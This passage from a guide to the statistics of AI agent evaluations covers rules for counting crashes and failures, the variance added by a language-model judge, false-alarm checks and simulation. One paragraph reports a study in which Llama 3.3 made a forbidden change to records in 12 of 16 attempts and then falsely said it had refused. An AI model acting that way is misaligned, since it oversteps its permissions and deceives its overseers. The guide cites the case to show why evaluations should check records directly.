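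A sensible rule is to count an attempt as a failure if the agent caused the problem, for example by looping until it ran out of time, and to rerun it if the infrastructure did. The team should set this rule before the test and apply it to both versions. Terminal-Bench's maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity before choosing their new resource limits. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or excessively long outputs, which the agent caused. When the cause is unclear, the team can calculate the result twice, once counting the doubtful attempts as failures and once as successes. *evalpower* accepts a second failure count for this purpose. If the two calculations lead to different decisions, more trials won't help until someone has investigated the errors.

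### Noise from a model used as a judge

When a language model grades the work, its own randomness adds to the variance of each score. With σ_a² for the variance between attempts, σ_j² for the variance between repeated gradings of one attempt, and J gradings of each attempt,

variance of one attempt's score = σ_a² + σ_j²/J

The judge usually adds less variance than the differences between repeated runs. In *EVA-Bench*, differences between repeated conversations accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance on metrics graded by a model, while the judge's randomness accounted for 5.5% to 37.5%. Kaplan attributes 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons to the model that classified the answers. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating a new response added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as grading the same response again, so the paper recommends generating more responses rather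 than regrading existing ones.

This advice is less clear-cut for agents, whose attempts can cost far more than a grading. The best number of gradings per attempt is

J* = √( (σ_j² × cost of an attempt) / (σ_a² × cost of a grading) )

If the variance between attempts is twice the variance between gradings of the same attempt, and an attempt costs twenty times as much as a grading, about three gradings per attempt are optimal. Those gradings still count as one trial because they all assess the same piece of work.

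Scores often vary more between judges than when one judge grades the same answer repeatedly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054 for repeated grading by one judge and 0.100 to 0.221 between three judges. The variances therefore differ by a factor of about 5 to 17, although the paper reports the two- to fourfold ratio of the standard deviations as a difference in variance. On one metric, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823, so changing the judge between two measurements could look like a large change in the agent. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, to consistent differences between judges, which more trials with the same judge won't reduce.

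Using the same judge for both versions cancels out its general strictness or leniency, so if the judge changes, the team should regrade the old version's stored work with the new judge. Errors that affect only one version do not cancel out. In 12 of 16 attempts at one task in Khurdi's study, Llama 3.3 made a forbidden change and then said it had refused. A judge that relied on the agent's closing message would have passed all 12, so a test of agents that can alter records should check the records themselves.

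### Testing a version against itself

A developer can check the whole procedure by comparing a version with itself, since any change it then reports is a false alarm. Kaplan did this with 40 model configurations, each answering all the questions twice. For questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, which matches the expected 5%. This check is fairly rough, because two out of 40 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 17%. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate with 80% power takes about 150 comparisons.

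The two samples should be as far apart in time and conditions as the samples in the real test will be. If the team normally tests the old version on Monday and the new one on Thursday, it should take these samples on Monday and Thursday too. Two samples from the same server instance would not have revealed the differences Kaplan found between instances.

It is also worth checking that the test can detect a known change. To do this, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice, and its rate of aligned answers about self-interest fell by 12 percentage points. An agent developer could do the same by disabling a tool or deleting an important instruction. Fernandez and colleagues ran a script that pressed random keys and found that it passed several of their tests too easily, so they tightened two, replaced one and dropped another.

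Simulation can test a design before the team pays for any attempts. For the running example, the steps are:

1. Draw a success chance for each of the 500 tasks from a beta distribution with parameters 0.34 and 0.66, which gives the right average score and an intraclass correlation of 0.5.
2. Simulate both versions with these same chances, and add the expected complications, such as daily shifts and crashes.
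3. Apply the planned analysis, including its rules for exclusions and early stopping.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The share of repetitions that report a change is the false-alarm rate.
5. Raise or lower the candidate's chances until its average score differs by Δ, and repeat the simulation to find the power.

With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.4 points for 80% power. If the power is too low, the developer can add trials and rerun the simulation.

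A simulation can't reveal a problem that its author left out. If it assumes that attempts are independent, an analysis that relies on independence will look valid even if real attempts are not independent. A team with enough old results can instead resample whole days of real suite runs, which preserves any dependence within each day, including kinds nobody thought to simulate.
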